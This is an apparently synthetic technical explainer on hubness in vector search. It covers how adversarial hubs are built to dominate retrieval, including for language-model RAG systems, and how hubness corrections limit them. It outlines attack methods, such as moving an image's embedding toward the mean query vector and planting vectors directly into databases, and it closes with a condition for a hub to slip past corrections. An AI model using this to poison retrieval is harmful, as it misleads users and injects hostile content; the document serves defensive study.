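# Hubness corrections as a defence against adversarial hubs in embedding retrieval

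## Natural hubs, adversarial hubs and how an attack is measured

Hubness is the tendency of a few stored items, called hubs, to rank among the best matches for a great many queries in search systems that compare items as vectors, or long lists of numbers. Natural hubs arise from the geometry of the data. They are a nuisance because the same song or photograph keeps appearing while other items never do. Researchers have therefore devised hubness corrections, which rescale similarity scores or shift the vectors so that hubs come up less often. Security researchers have since shown that attackers can also create hubs. An adversarial hub is an item altered or planted to appear in thousands of unrelated searches, carrying an advertisement, a false claim or hidden instructions for a language model. Most designers of hubness corrections were trying to reduce natural hubs and did not consider an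 attacker.

### Embeddings and nearest-neighbour search

An embedding model is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a vector: a list of numbers of fixed length, often several hundred or a few thousand. This vector is the input's embedding. Training adjusts the network until inputs with related meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of agreement between two vectors a and b is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

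cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, it equals a · b.

Some models put several kinds of input into one space. ImageBind, a model from Meta, embeds pictures, text and sound together, so a photograph of a dog on a beach and the sentence "a dog on a beach" have vectors that point in roughly the same direction. A user can then search unlabelled pictures by typing a sentence.

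The gallery is the set of stored items that a search can return. The system embeds every gallery item in advance. When a query arrives, the system embeds it, computes its similarity to the gallery vectors and returns the k items with the highest scores, called the query's k nearest neighbours. Vector databases are built for this kind of search, and the larger ones use approximate indexes, which avoid comparing the query with every stored vector. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common use of these databases, the top results go to a language model as source material for its answer. The basic procedure selects items only by the position of their vectors and doesn't check whether they are really about the query.

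### Why natural hubs arise

In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) measured hubness by k-occurrence, written Nₖ(x), which is the number of times an item x appears in the k-nearest-neighbour lists of the other items in the data set. Each list has exactly k places, so the average of Nₖ over the data set is always k, and an item that appears in more lists leaves fewer places for others. In a search system, one can count over the lists returned for queries instead.

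One experiment used 10,000 random points in 3, 20 and 100 dimensions and counted how often each point appeared among the k = 5 nearest neighbours of other points. In 3 dimensions the counts spread around 5 about as much as chance would produce. In 100 dimensions, with normally distributed coordinates, a few points had counts of several hundred. The skewness of the counts rose from 0.118 in 3 dimensions to 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100. Skewness is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and grows as the right-hand tail lengthens. The pattern was weaker in fifty real data sets, where skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary. A 1,024-dimensional embedding whose numbers largely duplicate one another should therefore produce fewer hubs than its length suggests.

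The cause is where a point lies relative to the centre of the data. For any point x, and data points xᵢ with mean m,

average of ‖x − xᵢ‖² = ‖x − m‖² + V

where V is the average squared distance of the data from their own mean. V is the same whatever x is, so a point near the mean is closer, on average, to all the others. That much is true in any number of dimensions. In 3 dimensions it hardly affects the neighbour lists, because a point on the edge of the cloud has plenty of close neighbours on its own side.

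In 100 dimensions, points no longer have such close neighbours. With standard normal coordinates, most points lie about 10 units from the mean, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and two random points lie about 14.1 units apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. Because the distances are so similar, a small advantage decides which point is nearest. A point 8.6 units from the mean, two standard deviations closer than usual, is typically 13.2 units from other points instead of 14.1. This advantage over ordinary points is nearly one standard deviation, and it holds for distances to points on all sides of the mean.

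Radovanović and colleagues proved that, beyond some number of dimensions, this lead keeps growing as dimensions increase. They left to later work a proof of how fast the skewness of k-occurrence grows with the lead, so the evidence for that link comes from the simulations and older limit theorems.

Real data usually fall into clusters, and in most of the fifty data sets the count correlated more strongly with distance to the nearest cluster centre than with distance to the overall mean. Hubs also lay in sparse regions, because few points in a high-dimensional cloud are near its centre, and those closer to it than the rest become hubs.

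One combination in the simulations, cosine distance on normally distributed data centred at the origin, produced no marked hubs. These points are spread evenly in all directions from the origin, so no direction is more central than another. The embeddings of trained models lack this symmetry and crowd towards one side.

### How an attacker makes a hub

An attacker can use this account to decide where to place a hub. The best spot is the centre, which is nearly empty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, found almost no stored vectors close to the overall centre or the centres of individual clusters in a standard collection of text passages.

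Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, credit Zhang and colleagues with the first extensive study of such attacks on systems that search across text, images and sound. Zhang and colleagues start with an ordinary picture and a sample of queries. They embed the queries and average the vectors to get c. They then adjust the picture's pixels step by step, using the embedding model's gradient to turn the picture's embedding towards c. No colour value may move more than 16 from its original value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so the picture still looks much the same to a person.

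An attacker who wants high similarity to everybody's queries can aim at the average query vector, c, without working through the queries one by one. If the query vectors have length 1, their mean cosine similarity to any vector h of length 1 is h · c, which is largest when h points along c.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MS COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions. The test gallery holds 5,000 images, and the queries are their 25,000 captions, five per image. An image ranks first for five queries on average. The strongest natural hub in the gallery ranked first for 102, and one adversarial hub, built with ImageBind from 100 randomly chosen captions, ranked first for 21,136, about 207 times as many.

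The average cosine similarities explain most of this. A caption has an average similarity of 0.311 to its own image, the correct answer, and 0.392 to the hub. Captions and images match loosely enough in the shared space that an irrelevant image near the centre of the captions scores higher than the right image usually does. The centre itself has an average similarity of 0.454 to the captions, the highest any single vector could reach, so the bounded pixel changes moved the image most of the way there. Some captions have a similarity above 0.392 to their own image, and about one caption in nine still retrieved its own image first.

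A variation on the attack supports the explanation. When the attack targeted the medoid, the most central of the actual queries, instead of the average, the hub ranked first for only 11.8% of captions. Even the most central real caption has features of its own that separate it from the others.

The attack is much weaker when the queries are also images. On a data set of bird photographs, with ImageBind, the hub ranked first for 5.5% of queries, though it still reached the top ten for 87.7%. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this is due to the gap between kinds of input. In ImageBind, two random images have an average similarity of 0.292, compared with 0.014 for a random image and a random text. Ordinary images would therefore offer little competition to a hub placed near the captions, but much more to one placed at the centre of other images.

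The headline figure also depends on the attacker knowing the embedding model and having captions of the same kind as the users' queries. Hubs built from a video data set's captions ranked first for 35.8% of MS COCO captions, and hubs built from bird descriptions ranked first for 4.8%. When the attacker used substitute models instead of the target, success depended on how closely the substitutes resembled it. The success rate was 76.9% against ImageBind, whose image encoder derives from one of the substitutes, and 0.2% against AudioCLIP, which has a different architecture.

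These hubs are all universal, meant to come up for queries of every kind. A concept-specific hub (Habler and colleagues say "domain-specific") is meant to come up only for queries on one chosen subject. A vendor who wants to appear in searches for running shoes doesn't need to appear in others, and a hub that appears only in those searches is harder to notice. The attacker builds it the same way but averages only queries on the chosen subject. Zhang and colleagues chose subjects either by a shared word or by grouping the captions into 1,000 clusters of similar meaning. Hubs aimed at a word ranked first for 28.6% of the captions containing it and for 0.2% of captions in general. Hubs aimed at a cluster ranked first for every caption in the cluster and for 8.6% of captions in general.

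Attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. Zhang and colleagues alter an input, which the system's own model then embeds, so the hub must be the embedding of some permissible image. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who writes vectors directly into a database and attaches harmful text to them. Such a vector need not be the embedding of anything, so the attacker can place it exactly at a centre. This could happen in practice because people share text collections with precomputed embeddings on public sites, and users who load them seldom check that the vectors match the text.

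A hub can also be a text. The method in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (2026) finds a single text that, for many images, scores at least as high as their human-written captions.

### Measures of an attack

Studies of adversarial hub attacks measure the retrieval of relevant items to show the damage to ordinary users, and the retrieval of planted items to show the attacker's success.

- R@k for relevant items is the share of relevant items found in the top k results, averaged over queries. If a query has four relevant images and three of them are in the top ten, its R@10 is 75%.
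- R@k for a hub is the share of queries for which the planted hub appears in the top k results. A hub in the top ten for 600 of 1,000 queries has an R@10 of 60%.
- Median rank is the middle value, over all queries, of the position at which the item in question appears. Positions of 1, 1, 2, 40 and 900 give a median rank of 2.
- MO@10, or malicious occupancy, is the average share of the top ten results taken by planted items. Three planted passages in one query's top ten make 30% for that query.

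The MS COCO attack on ImageBind looks like this when Zhang and colleagues average over 100 separately built hubs:

| Gallery | Item measured | R@1 | R@5 | R@10 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a hub | Relevant image | 48.4% | 72.7% | 81.0% | 2.0 |
| With one hub | Relevant image | 10.9% | 69.6% | 79.8% | 2.9 |
| With one hub | The hub | 85.1% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 1.0 |

R@1 for relevant images collapses while R@10 barely moves, because a single hub can take only one place in each list and pushes the right image down by one. Someone monitoring only R@10 would see a loss of about one percentage point and might well miss an attack that had replaced the first result for most users. A rise in the hub's median rank can also mislead. A correction can move a concept-specific hub far down the list for captions in general without doing the same for the captions it was built to catch,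 so its rank has to be measured on those captions.

MO@10 suits attacks that plant many items. A single hub can fill only one of the ten results, so its MO@10 cannot exceed 10%. The MS COCO hub, with an R@10 of 99.0%, has an MO@10 of 9.9%. Li and colleagues planted one vector for every hundred stored. On HotpotQA, a question-answering collection, they used exact search and the text embedding model Contriever and measured an MO@10 of 77.0%, so planted vectors took an average of 7.7 of the ten results. At least one planted vector reached the top ten for 93.4% of queries, a figure more comparable to the R@10 of a single hub.

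Habler and colleagues estimate that a normal document appears in the top results for perhaps 2 to 5% of queries, and a hub for 20 to 50% or more. A universal hub is far outside the normal range, so a correction that measures how strongly each item attracts queries in general has a large signal to detect. A concept-specific hub may stay inside that range and still dominate the results for queries about its concept. The corrections come from work on natural hubs, which are much weaker than universal adversarial ones. On MS COCO, a natural hub ranked first for 102 captions and an adversarial hub for 21,136. This raises the question of whether methods that lower natural hubs also lower adversarial ones.

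## How the corrections change similarity scores

Hubness corrections consider how well an item matches the query and how strongly it attracts queries in general, and push down items that attract too many. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the existing methods into two families. Scaling methods keep the vectors and adjust the scores, so a hub needs a higher raw similarity than other items to reach the top. Centring methods move the vectors so that they spread more evenly and fewer sit near the centre.

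Several scaling methods come from research on word translation, where the query is a word in one language, the gallery is the vocabulary of another, and a hub is a word returned as the translation of many unrelated words. The formulas also work for pictures and songs because they use only similarity scores. Most also need a query bank, which is a stored sample of typical queries. Below, q is the user's query, g is a gallery item, b₁ to b_N are the N queries in the bank, and s(q, g) is the uncorrected similarity of q and g.

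### A universal hub in numbers

Suppose a user types "a dog on a beach" into a photo search. The right photo has a similarity of 0.31 to the query, and a universal hub has 0.39. These invented figures are close to the averages Zhang and colleagues measured in their attack on ImageBind. The query bank holds four queries, one of which also describes a dog on a beach.

| Query | Similarity to the right photo | Similarity to the hub |
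|---|---|---|
| The user's query | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Bank query 1 (a dog on a beach) | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Bank query 2 (unrelated) | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Bank query 3 (unrelated) | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Bank query 4 (unrelated) | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Without a correction, the hub scores 0.39, which is 0.08 higher than the photo. The first row doesn't show that anything is wrong, since a very good photo could also score 0.39. The difference is visible only down the columns, where the hub matches all four bank queries and the photo matches one.

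### Inverted softmax

Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, devised the inverted softmax for translating words between English and Italian. They started from the ordinary softmax, which turns the similarities between one query and all the items into probabilities:

softmax(q, g) = exp(β s(q, g)) / Σ exp(β s(q, g′)), summed over all gallery items g′

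The number β, called the inverse temperature, controls how far the highest similarities outweigh the rest. The sum is the same for every item, so an ordinary softmax leaves the ranking as it was. Smith and colleagues inverted it by summing over queries instead:

IS(q, g) = exp(β s(q, g)) / Σ exp(β s(bᵢ, g)), summed over the bank queries bᵢ

The inverted softmax gives each candidate its own denominator. It estimates the probability that the candidate translates back into the source word, whereas an ordinary softmax estimates the probability that the source word translates into the candidate. A hub is a plausible translation of many words, so its denominator is large and its score is low. The original formula also has a factor that makes the values for each source word add up to 1, but this factor is the same for all candidates and doesn't affect their order.

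The sum should run over every source word, but to save time Smith and colleagues used 1,500 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000. They chose the value of β that made a dictionary of 5,000 known translations most probable.

With β = 20, the example works out like this:

- Hub: exp(7.8) / (4 × exp(7.8)) = 0.25
- Photo: exp(6.2) / (exp(6.2) + 3 × exp(0.2)) = 493 / (493 + 3.7) = 0.99

The photo now ranks first. The values look like probabilities here because the bank contains a query with the same scores as the user's. If bank query 1 were instead a fourth unrelated query, with a similarity of 0.01 to the photo, the photo's value would be about 101. The photo would still rank first, and the ranking is all a search uses.

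Liu and Ye (2019), in *A Strong and Robust Baseline for Text-Image Matching*, proposed the inverted softmax for searches between images and captions, with β = 30. Their denominator includes every query except the one being scored.

### Cross-domain similarity local scaling

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, wanted to translate words without any dictionary, and for them the inverted softmax had two drawbacks. It treats the two languages differently, because it adjusts for the popularity of target words and not of source words. It also needs a value for β, which is hard to choose without known translations to test it on. They proposed cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS:

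CSLS(q, g) = 2 s(q, g) − r(q) − r(g)

Here r(q) is the average similarity between the query and its k nearest gallery items, and r(g) is the average similarity between the item and its k nearest queries. The formula is equivalent to [s(q, g) − r(q)] + [s(q, g) − r(g)]. The first bracket is how far this match exceeds the query's usual good matches, and the second is how far it exceeds the item's. The correction therefore raises the scores of isolated items and lowers those of items in dense regions.

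"Cross-domain" in cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) means that each word's neighbours come from the other language. Conneau and colleagues compare English words only with Italian ones. They adapted the idea from an earlier local scaling method that worked within a single set of points.

In a search, r(q) is the same for every item. As *Improving Word Translation via Two-Stage Contrastive Learning* (2022) notes, it can therefore be left out of the ranking. With k = 2, the example gives:

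- Hub: 2 × 0.39 − (0.39 + 0.39)/2 = 0.39
- Photo: 2 × 0.31 − (0.31 + 0.01)/2 = 0.46

The photo ranks first again, but this depends on k. With k = 1, the photo's only neighbour is the other query about a dog on a beach, so r(g) is 0.31 and the photo's score falls to 0.31. The hub's score stays at 0.39, so the hub ranks first. With k = 4, the photo scores 0.54. When k is small, an ordinary item's neighbours can all be queries for which it is the right answer, and the correction then penalises it for being relevant. Liu and Ye use k = 10, as does the work on two-stage contrastive learning.

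A single k may also suit some items better than others. In *SATTC*, Huang and Zhu (2026) match recordings of brain activity to the pictures people were viewing. They argue that a fixed k penalises strong hubs too little and rare but correct items too much. Their version of CSLS estimates the density around each query and item, and uses more neighbours where the density is higher. With the same k at every density, it would be standard CSLS. They then combine the result with a second set of scores, which adds a bonus when a query and an item are each other's best match and penalises some of the most popular items.

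### Nearest neighbour normalisation and the common form

Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, proposed a correction with one adjustable weight, α:

NNN(q, g) = s(q, g) − α × (average of the k highest similarities between g and the bank queries)

α and k are tuned on held-out training data. One experiment, on pictures of people at work, used α = 0.75 and k = 16.

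The average in this formula is the r(g) of CSLS. Dropping r(q) from CSLS and halving the rest gives s(q, g) − ½ r(g). Neither step changes the ranking for a given query, because r(q) is the same for every item and halving every score preserves their order. With the same bank and the same k, CSLS therefore ranks items exactly as nearest neighbour normalisation does at α = ½.

The inverted softmax has the same shape, as Pan and colleagues show. Taking the logarithm of each value and dividing by β leaves the order unchanged and gives

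s(q, g) − (1/β) log Σ exp(β s(bᵢ, g))

The part after the minus sign is a soft maximum of the item's similarities to the bank. It is at least as high as the highest similarity and exceeds it by at most (log N)/β, which is 0.07 in the example. The excess depends on how many bank queries share the top value. The photo is much more similar to one query than to the rest, and its soft maximum is 0.310. The hub is equally similar to all four, and its soft maximum is 0.459. Lowering β gives weaker matches more weight, and as β approaches zero the soft maximum becomes the average similarity over the whole bank, plus a constant shared by all items.

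All three corrections can therefore take one form:

corrected score = similarity − weight × the item's general attraction

| Correction | General attraction | Weight | Hub | Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSLS, k = 2 | Average of the two highest bank similarities | ½ | 0.39 − 0.195 = 0.195 | 0.31 − 0.08 = 0.23 |
| Inverted softmax, β = 20 | Soft maximum of the bank similarities | 1 | 0.39 − 0.459 = −0.069 | 0.31 − 0.310 = 0.000 |
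| Nearest neighbour normalisation, k = 2, α = 0.75 | Average of the two highest bank similarities | 0.75 | 0.39 − 0.293 = 0.098 | 0.31 − 0.12 = 0.19 |

The weight sets how much an item's general attraction lowers its score. In the example, the hub's raw similarity is 0.08 higher than the photo's, and its general attraction is 0.23 higher (0.39 against 0.16). The photo therefore outranks the hub once the weight exceeds 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35. A weight tuned on ordinary data could be too low to push a given hub below a good match.

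An item's general attraction doesn't depend on the user's query, so a system can compute it once and store it. Chowdhury and colleagues add a coordinate to each item's vector that holds the amount to subtract, and a coordinate of −1 to each query's vector. The dot product of the longer vectors is the old dot product minus that amount, so an index that searches by dot product returns the corrected ranking. The same method works for CSLS and the inverted softmax. It doesn't work with an index that first scales every vector to length 1, because the scaling would undo the correction.

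The example favours the corrections because the hub attracts every bank query equally and the bank resembles what users ask. Attacks on real systems fit these conditions less closely, and Li and colleagues found that hubness mitigation only partly protected against planted text vectors.

### Querybank normalisation and the dynamic inverted softmax

Earlier uses of the inverted softmax in image and video search took all the test queries as the bank. A working search engine can't do this, because its queries arrive one at a time. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, built the bank from training data instead, and described the existing corrections as variants of one procedure:

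1. Collect a bank of queries of the kind that users send, such as captions for a photo search.
2. Compute the similarity between every bank query and every gallery item, and store the table.
3. When a query arrives, compute its similarity to every gallery item.
4. Adjust these similarities with the stored table, using a formula of choice, and rank the items by the result.

CSLS, the inverted softmax and globally corrected retrieval all fit the last step. Globally corrected retrieval is a rank-based method from word translation and image labelling. It counts how many bank queries match each item better than the user's query does, and puts the items with the lowest counts first. It uses raw similarity mainly to break ties.

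All of these methods rely on the bank. Bogolin and colleagues found that a bank that covers the gallery poorly can make the ranking worse than no correction. For example, bank queries from a collection of film descriptions retrieved only a small part of a gallery of general videos. These queries provided little information about the popularity of the other videos, but the correction still changed those videos' scores.

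Their remedy is the dynamic inverted softmax, which applies the correction only to some queries. It needs an activation set, which the system prepares in advance. This set contains every gallery item that appears in the top k results of at least one bank query. Bogolin and colleagues use k = 1, so an item enters the set if it ranks first for any bank query. The rule is then:

- If the item with the highest raw similarity to the user's query is in the activation set, every gallery item gets its inverted softmax score.
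- Otherwise, every gallery item keeps its raw similarity.

In the formula that Bogolin and colleagues give, the top raw result alone determines whether the system corrects every score in the gallery or none. Correcting only the items in the set would mix raw similarities with inverted softmax values, which are on different scales. The photo in the example has a raw similarity of 0.31 and an inverted softmax value of 0.99, so a ranking that mixed the two would mean little.

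The hub in the example ranks first for all four bank queries, so it is in the activation set. It also ranks first for the user's query, so the correction applies and gives the same 0.25 and 0.99 as before. If a query's top raw result is not in the activation set, the search applies no correction, so a hub that ranks first for no bank query can still rank first for a user's query. Bogolin and colleagues found that β = 20 worked well across data sets, and they used a different value only for one video model whose similarities were already on another scale.

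### Dual-bank normalisation

A query bank measures how much an item attracts queries. In *Balance Act*, Wang, Jian and Xue (2023) add a gallery bank, a stored sample of items of the same kind as those in the gallery, reasoning that a hub is also close to other gallery items. To support this, they prove that if gallery items and queries both have symmetrical distributions, an item nearer the centre of the gallery also has a smaller expected squared distance to the queries.

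The theorem holds on average over the directions in which an item might lie from the gallery's centre, but not for every item. The identity in the previous section, applied to queries, shows that an item's average squared distance to them depends on its distance from their centre. Where pictures and text occupy separate regions, as they do in ImageBind, a picture can lie near the centre of the pictures but on the side away from the text. The gallery bank therefore provides useful extra evidence about a hub, but it can't replace the query bank.

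The basic version, dual inverted softmax or DualIS, computes one inverted softmax with each bank and multiplies them:

DualIS(q, g) = [exp(β₁ s(q, g)) / Σ exp(β₁ s(ĝⱼ, g))] × [exp(β₂ s(q, g)) / Σ exp(β₂ s(bᵢ, g))]

The first sum runs over the items ĝⱼ in the gallery bank, and the second over the queries bᵢ in the query bank. Both banks come from training or validation data, and each has its own inverse temperature.

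This method also fits the common form. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β₁ + β₂ leaves the raw similarity minus a weighted average of two soft maxima, one from each bank. The two temperatures set the weights, which are β₁/(β₁ + β₂) and β₂/(β₁ + β₂). Because these add up to 1, the gallery bank replaces part of the evidence from queries with evidence from items without increasing the penalty's total weight.

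Wang and colleagues also offer a dynamic version, DualDIS, with one activation set for each bank. They write that it rescales only the items in these sets, but their equation uses the same condition as Bogolin and colleagues' formula, under which the top raw result determines whether the whole gallery is rescaled. The equation checks the two sets separately, so a query can trigger the correction from one bank and not the other.

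### Sinkhorn normalisation

Pan and colleagues started by asking why the inverted softmax works. They imagine a table with a row for each query and a column for each item, in which every cell holds the probability of that pairing. If some columns add up to far more than others, those items are hubs. One can look for the table that stays as close as possible to the similarities, keeps its probabilities reasonably spread out and gives every item the same total. In symbols, it maximises

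Σ s(bᵢ, g) π(bᵢ, g) + τ H(π)

where π is the table, H(π) is its entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, and τ sets how much the spread counts. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each cell must equal exp((s(bᵢ, g) − f(g))/τ), with one number f(g) for each item. The requirement that every column have the same total then fixes f(g), and the result, up to a constant factor, is the inverted softmax with β = 1/τ.

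The inverted softmax thus gives all items equal shares, but it places no condition on the rows. One query may end up with far more probability than another, and Pan and colleagues argue that this distorts the estimate of how popular each item is. Sinkhorn normalisation adds the missing condition, so that all queries have equal totals as well. The steps are:

1. Compute exp(s(bᵢ, g)/τ) for every bank query and every item.
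2. Multiply each row by whatever factor gives all rows the same total.
3. Multiply each column by whatever factor gives all columns the same total, which slightly upsets the rows.
4. Repeat the previous two steps until both conditions very nearly hold.

Each item has an overall column factor v(g), which is small for hubs, and its corrected score is s(q, g) + τ log v(g). The score omits the row factors because each is the same for every item in a query's results and so doesn't affect their ranking. The correction again adds one number per item to the similarity, but that number now depends on the rest of the gallery as well as on the bank.

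The worked example shows a drawback of this dependence. Its gallery has two items, so each must receive half of the total probability, although only one bank query in four is about the photo. With τ = 0.05 (β = 20), the photo reaches its half by taking about a third of the probability of each unrelated query. Its corrected score is 0.27 above the hub's, compared with 0.07 under the inverted softmax. The ranking is right, but the wide margin comes partly from the false assumption that bank queries divide evenly among the gallery items.

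In a real system the bank comes from training data, and many of its queries describe things that the gallery doesn't contain. Dual-bank Sinkhorn normalisation deals with this by adding a target bank, a sample of training items, to the gallery while the system computes the factors. In the example, one could add the pictures that the three unrelated queries describe. Those queries would then have a proper match and would no longer have to be assigned to the photo. The system never returns the added items as results.

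Wang and colleagues instead compare each gallery item with their stored items, treating the stored items as extra queries. Pan and colleagues object that pictures are a poor substitute for the captions users type, and that adding them makes the bank less like real queries. Their own target bank would have no effect on the inverted softmax, which adjusts each item using only that item and the queries.

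### Mutual proximity

Schnitzer and colleagues proposed mutual proximity in 2012 for collections in which the items themselves serve as queries. A music service that recommends songs similar to the one now playing is such a case, and it needs no separate query bank. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2022), in *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use the version that counts actual distances:

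MP(x, t) = (number of items j that are farther from x than t is, and also farther from t than x is) / n

Here n is the number of items in the collection. The value is close to 1 when x and t are near the top of each other's neighbour lists. Hoedt and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a new distance, and recommend the songs with the smallest distances.

Mutual proximity relies on closeness to a hub usually being one-sided. It scores two songs by the fraction of the collection that is farther from both of them than they are from each other. In a collection of 1,000 songs, suppose a hub is the nearest neighbour of song A. The other 998 songs are all farther from A than the hub is, but only 500 are farther from the hub than A is, so the mutual proximity of A and the hub is 0.50. Song B is A's second-nearest neighbour, and A is B's third-nearest. At most three songs are closer to A or B than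 the two are to each other, so their mutual proximity is at least 0.995, and B replaces the hub at the top of A's list.

The adjustment depends only on the order of the distances, not on the size of the differences between them. It also depends on the particular pair, whereas methods in the common form subtract the same amount from an item for every query. A hub therefore stays in the lists of the few songs that are truly near it and drops out of the others.

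### Centring, z-scores and noHub

Centring acts on the cause of natural hubs, which is the advantage that items near the middle of the data have. In its simplest form, it subtracts a set's average vector m from every vector in the set, which moves the centre to the origin.

What this achieves depends on which vectors change. Suppose a system ranks by dot product and subtracts the average of the bank queries, c, from the user's query. The new score is

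(q − c) · g = q · g − c · g

and c · g is the item's average dot product with the whole bank. This is the common form once more, with a weight of 1 and the plain average as the general attraction. In the example the hub falls to 0.39 − 0.39 = 0 and the photo to 0.31 − 0.085 = 0.225. Chowdhury and colleagues describe an existing method of this kind, distribution normalisation, which subtracts the average from both text and image vectors. They call it a first-order approximation of the softmax corrections. That agrees with the behaviour of the inverted softmax at low β, where the soft maximum turns into an average.

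Subtracting an average from the gallery vectors alone has no such effect. It changes every item's dot product with the query by the same amount, q · m, and the ranking stays as it was. For centring the gallery to matter, the system must also change the lengths of the vectors. Centring with length normalisation, or CL2, does both:

CL2(x) = (x − m) / ‖x − m‖

Every vector then has a length of 1, so all items are equally far from the origin. If the origin is also the average of the new vectors, the identity in the previous section gives all items the same average squared distance to the rest, and no item is central. In practice, rescaling moves the average slightly away from the origin, so this holds only approximately. Items that were close to m change most. Subtracting m from a vector 0.1 away from it leaves a vector of length 0.1, which rescaling makes ten times longer, so the small differences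 between the original vector and m now determine its whole direction. A vector exactly at m becomes zero, and the formula is undefined for it.

Whitening subtracts the average, then stretches the data in directions where they vary little and compresses them where they vary a lot, so that the spread is about the same in every direction. Huang and Zhu do this before applying CSLS. They whiten each person's brain recordings separately, because averages and spreads differ between people, and then scale all vectors to length 1.

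Z-score normalisation subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation:

z = (x − average) / standard deviation

Standardisation can refer to several procedures. One standardises each vector using the average and standard deviation of its own coordinates, so the result always has the same length and its coordinates add up to zero. Another standardises each coordinate over the whole collection, which centres the vectors and gives every axis the same spread. Huang and Zhu also mention standardising the similarity scores themselves, using one average and one standard deviation for the entire table. This puts the scores on a convenient scale but can't change a ranking by itself, because it treats all the scores alike.

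The most thorough of these methods, noHub, computes new vectors for the entire data set. *Hubs in Space* found no strong hubs among points spread evenly in all directions from the origin, and noHub, described in *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (2023), aims to produce such an arrangement. It places all the items on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere and moves them step by step to reduce a weighted sum of two penalties. One penalty grows when items that were close to each other drift apart, and the other grows when items crowd together. The method needs both because the first alone would preserve the old clusters and their hubs, while the second alone would spread the items perfectly evenly and make their positions meaningless. A variant, noHub-S, also uses the class labels of any items that have them.

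noHub comes from few-shot classification, in which a program has to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples. It was built for the case in which all the items to be classified are available at once, so that they can take part in the rearrangement. A search engine doesn't know its future queries, and a new query has no place on the sphere until the system computes one for it.

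## Which hubs a correction can lower in principle

The correction formulas limit what any item can score, whatever picture or vector an attacker produces. Pan and colleagues proved one of these limits, a fixed total under the inverted softmax. The other limits below follow from the formulas in a few steps and do not come from a published source. The examples use invented similarities except where they cite a measurement.

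### The fixed total under the inverted softmax

Suppose a system uses the inverted softmax to score one item g against every query in the bank. All these scores have the same denominator, which is the sum of exp(β s(bᵢ, g)) over the bank, and their numerators add up to exactly that sum. Therefore

IS(b₁, g) + IS(b₂, g) + … + IS(b_N, g) = 1

for every item. A universal hub that is equally similar to all N bank queries scores 1/N on each. If the attacker raises its similarity to all of them by the same amount, the numerators and the denominator grow by the same factor and the score stays at 1/N.

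A hub aimed at m of the bank queries can do much better. If its similarity to those m queries exceeds its similarity to the rest by Δ, its score on each of them is

1 / (m + (N − m) exp(−βΔ))

which is close to 1/m when βΔ is large. Take a bank that holds all 25,000 captions of the MS COCO test set. A universal hub scores 0.00004 on each caption, while a hub aimed at 25 captions can score up to 0.04 on each of those. A photo with five captions of its own can reach 0.2 on each, so in the ideal case it beats both hubs.

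An ordinary photo may fall far short of that. Suppose its similarity is 0.311 to each of its own captions and 0.014 to each unrelated one, the averages that Zhang, Suya and colleagues measured in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024). At β = 20, the 24,995 unrelated captions would make up 93% of the photo's total, leaving a share of about 0.014 for each of its own. At β = 50, the setting Pan and colleagues use (a temperature of 0.02), each of its own captions would keep almost the full 0.2. With a large bank, the inverse temperature therefore determines whether an item's total reflects its strongest matches or mostly its similarity to unrelated entries.

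The total covers only queries in the bank. For a user's query q close to a bank query b, both of length 1, an item's two similarities can differ by at most ‖q − b‖, so

IS(q, g) ≤ exp(β‖q − b‖) × IS(b, g)

With β = 20, a user's query with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to a bank query could score up to 17 times as high as the bank query. At a similarity of 0.9, the factor is about 7,700. Few items would come near these extremes, but the guarantee weakens fast as users' queries move away from the bank.

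### The cap under mutual proximity

Mutual proximity limits scores in another way, by capping how many songs any one song can score highly with. For a song t to have a mutual proximity of at least 1 − e with a song x, at least (1 − e)n of the n songs must be farther from t than x is. This means x must be among the e·n songs closest to t, so t can score 1 − e or more with at most e·n others. In a collection of 5,000 songs, no song can score 0.99 or more with more than 50 others, however an attacker alters the audio.

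Mutual proximity caps a song's scores but not the number of lists in which it appears, because a place in a list also depends on the competing songs' scores. A song that appears in 35 lists must have a mutual proximity of 0.993 or less with at least one of the 35 songs those lists belong to. That can still be enough if the other candidates for that list score lower. Among their 5,000 songs, Hoedt and colleagues found one natural hub that still appeared in 35 lists after the correction. They count a song as a hub if it appears in at least 25 lists.

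A hub aimed at a small group of songs can stay under mutual proximity's cap. If an attacker places a song in the middle of a tight group of 25 others, its mutual proximity to each of them can be about 0.995. Mutual proximity has one advantage over the inverted softmax, which is that it uses no separate bank that might misrepresent the queries.

### The survival condition

In the common form of CSLS, the inverted softmax and nearest neighbour normalisation, write w for the weight and A for general attraction. A hub h then ranks above the relevant item p for a query q when

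s(q, h) − s(q, p) > w × [A(h) − A(p)]

The left side is the hub's lead in raw similarity, and the right side is the weight times the hub's excess in general attraction. An attacker can therefore get a hub past a correction by increasing the lead or keeping the excess small.

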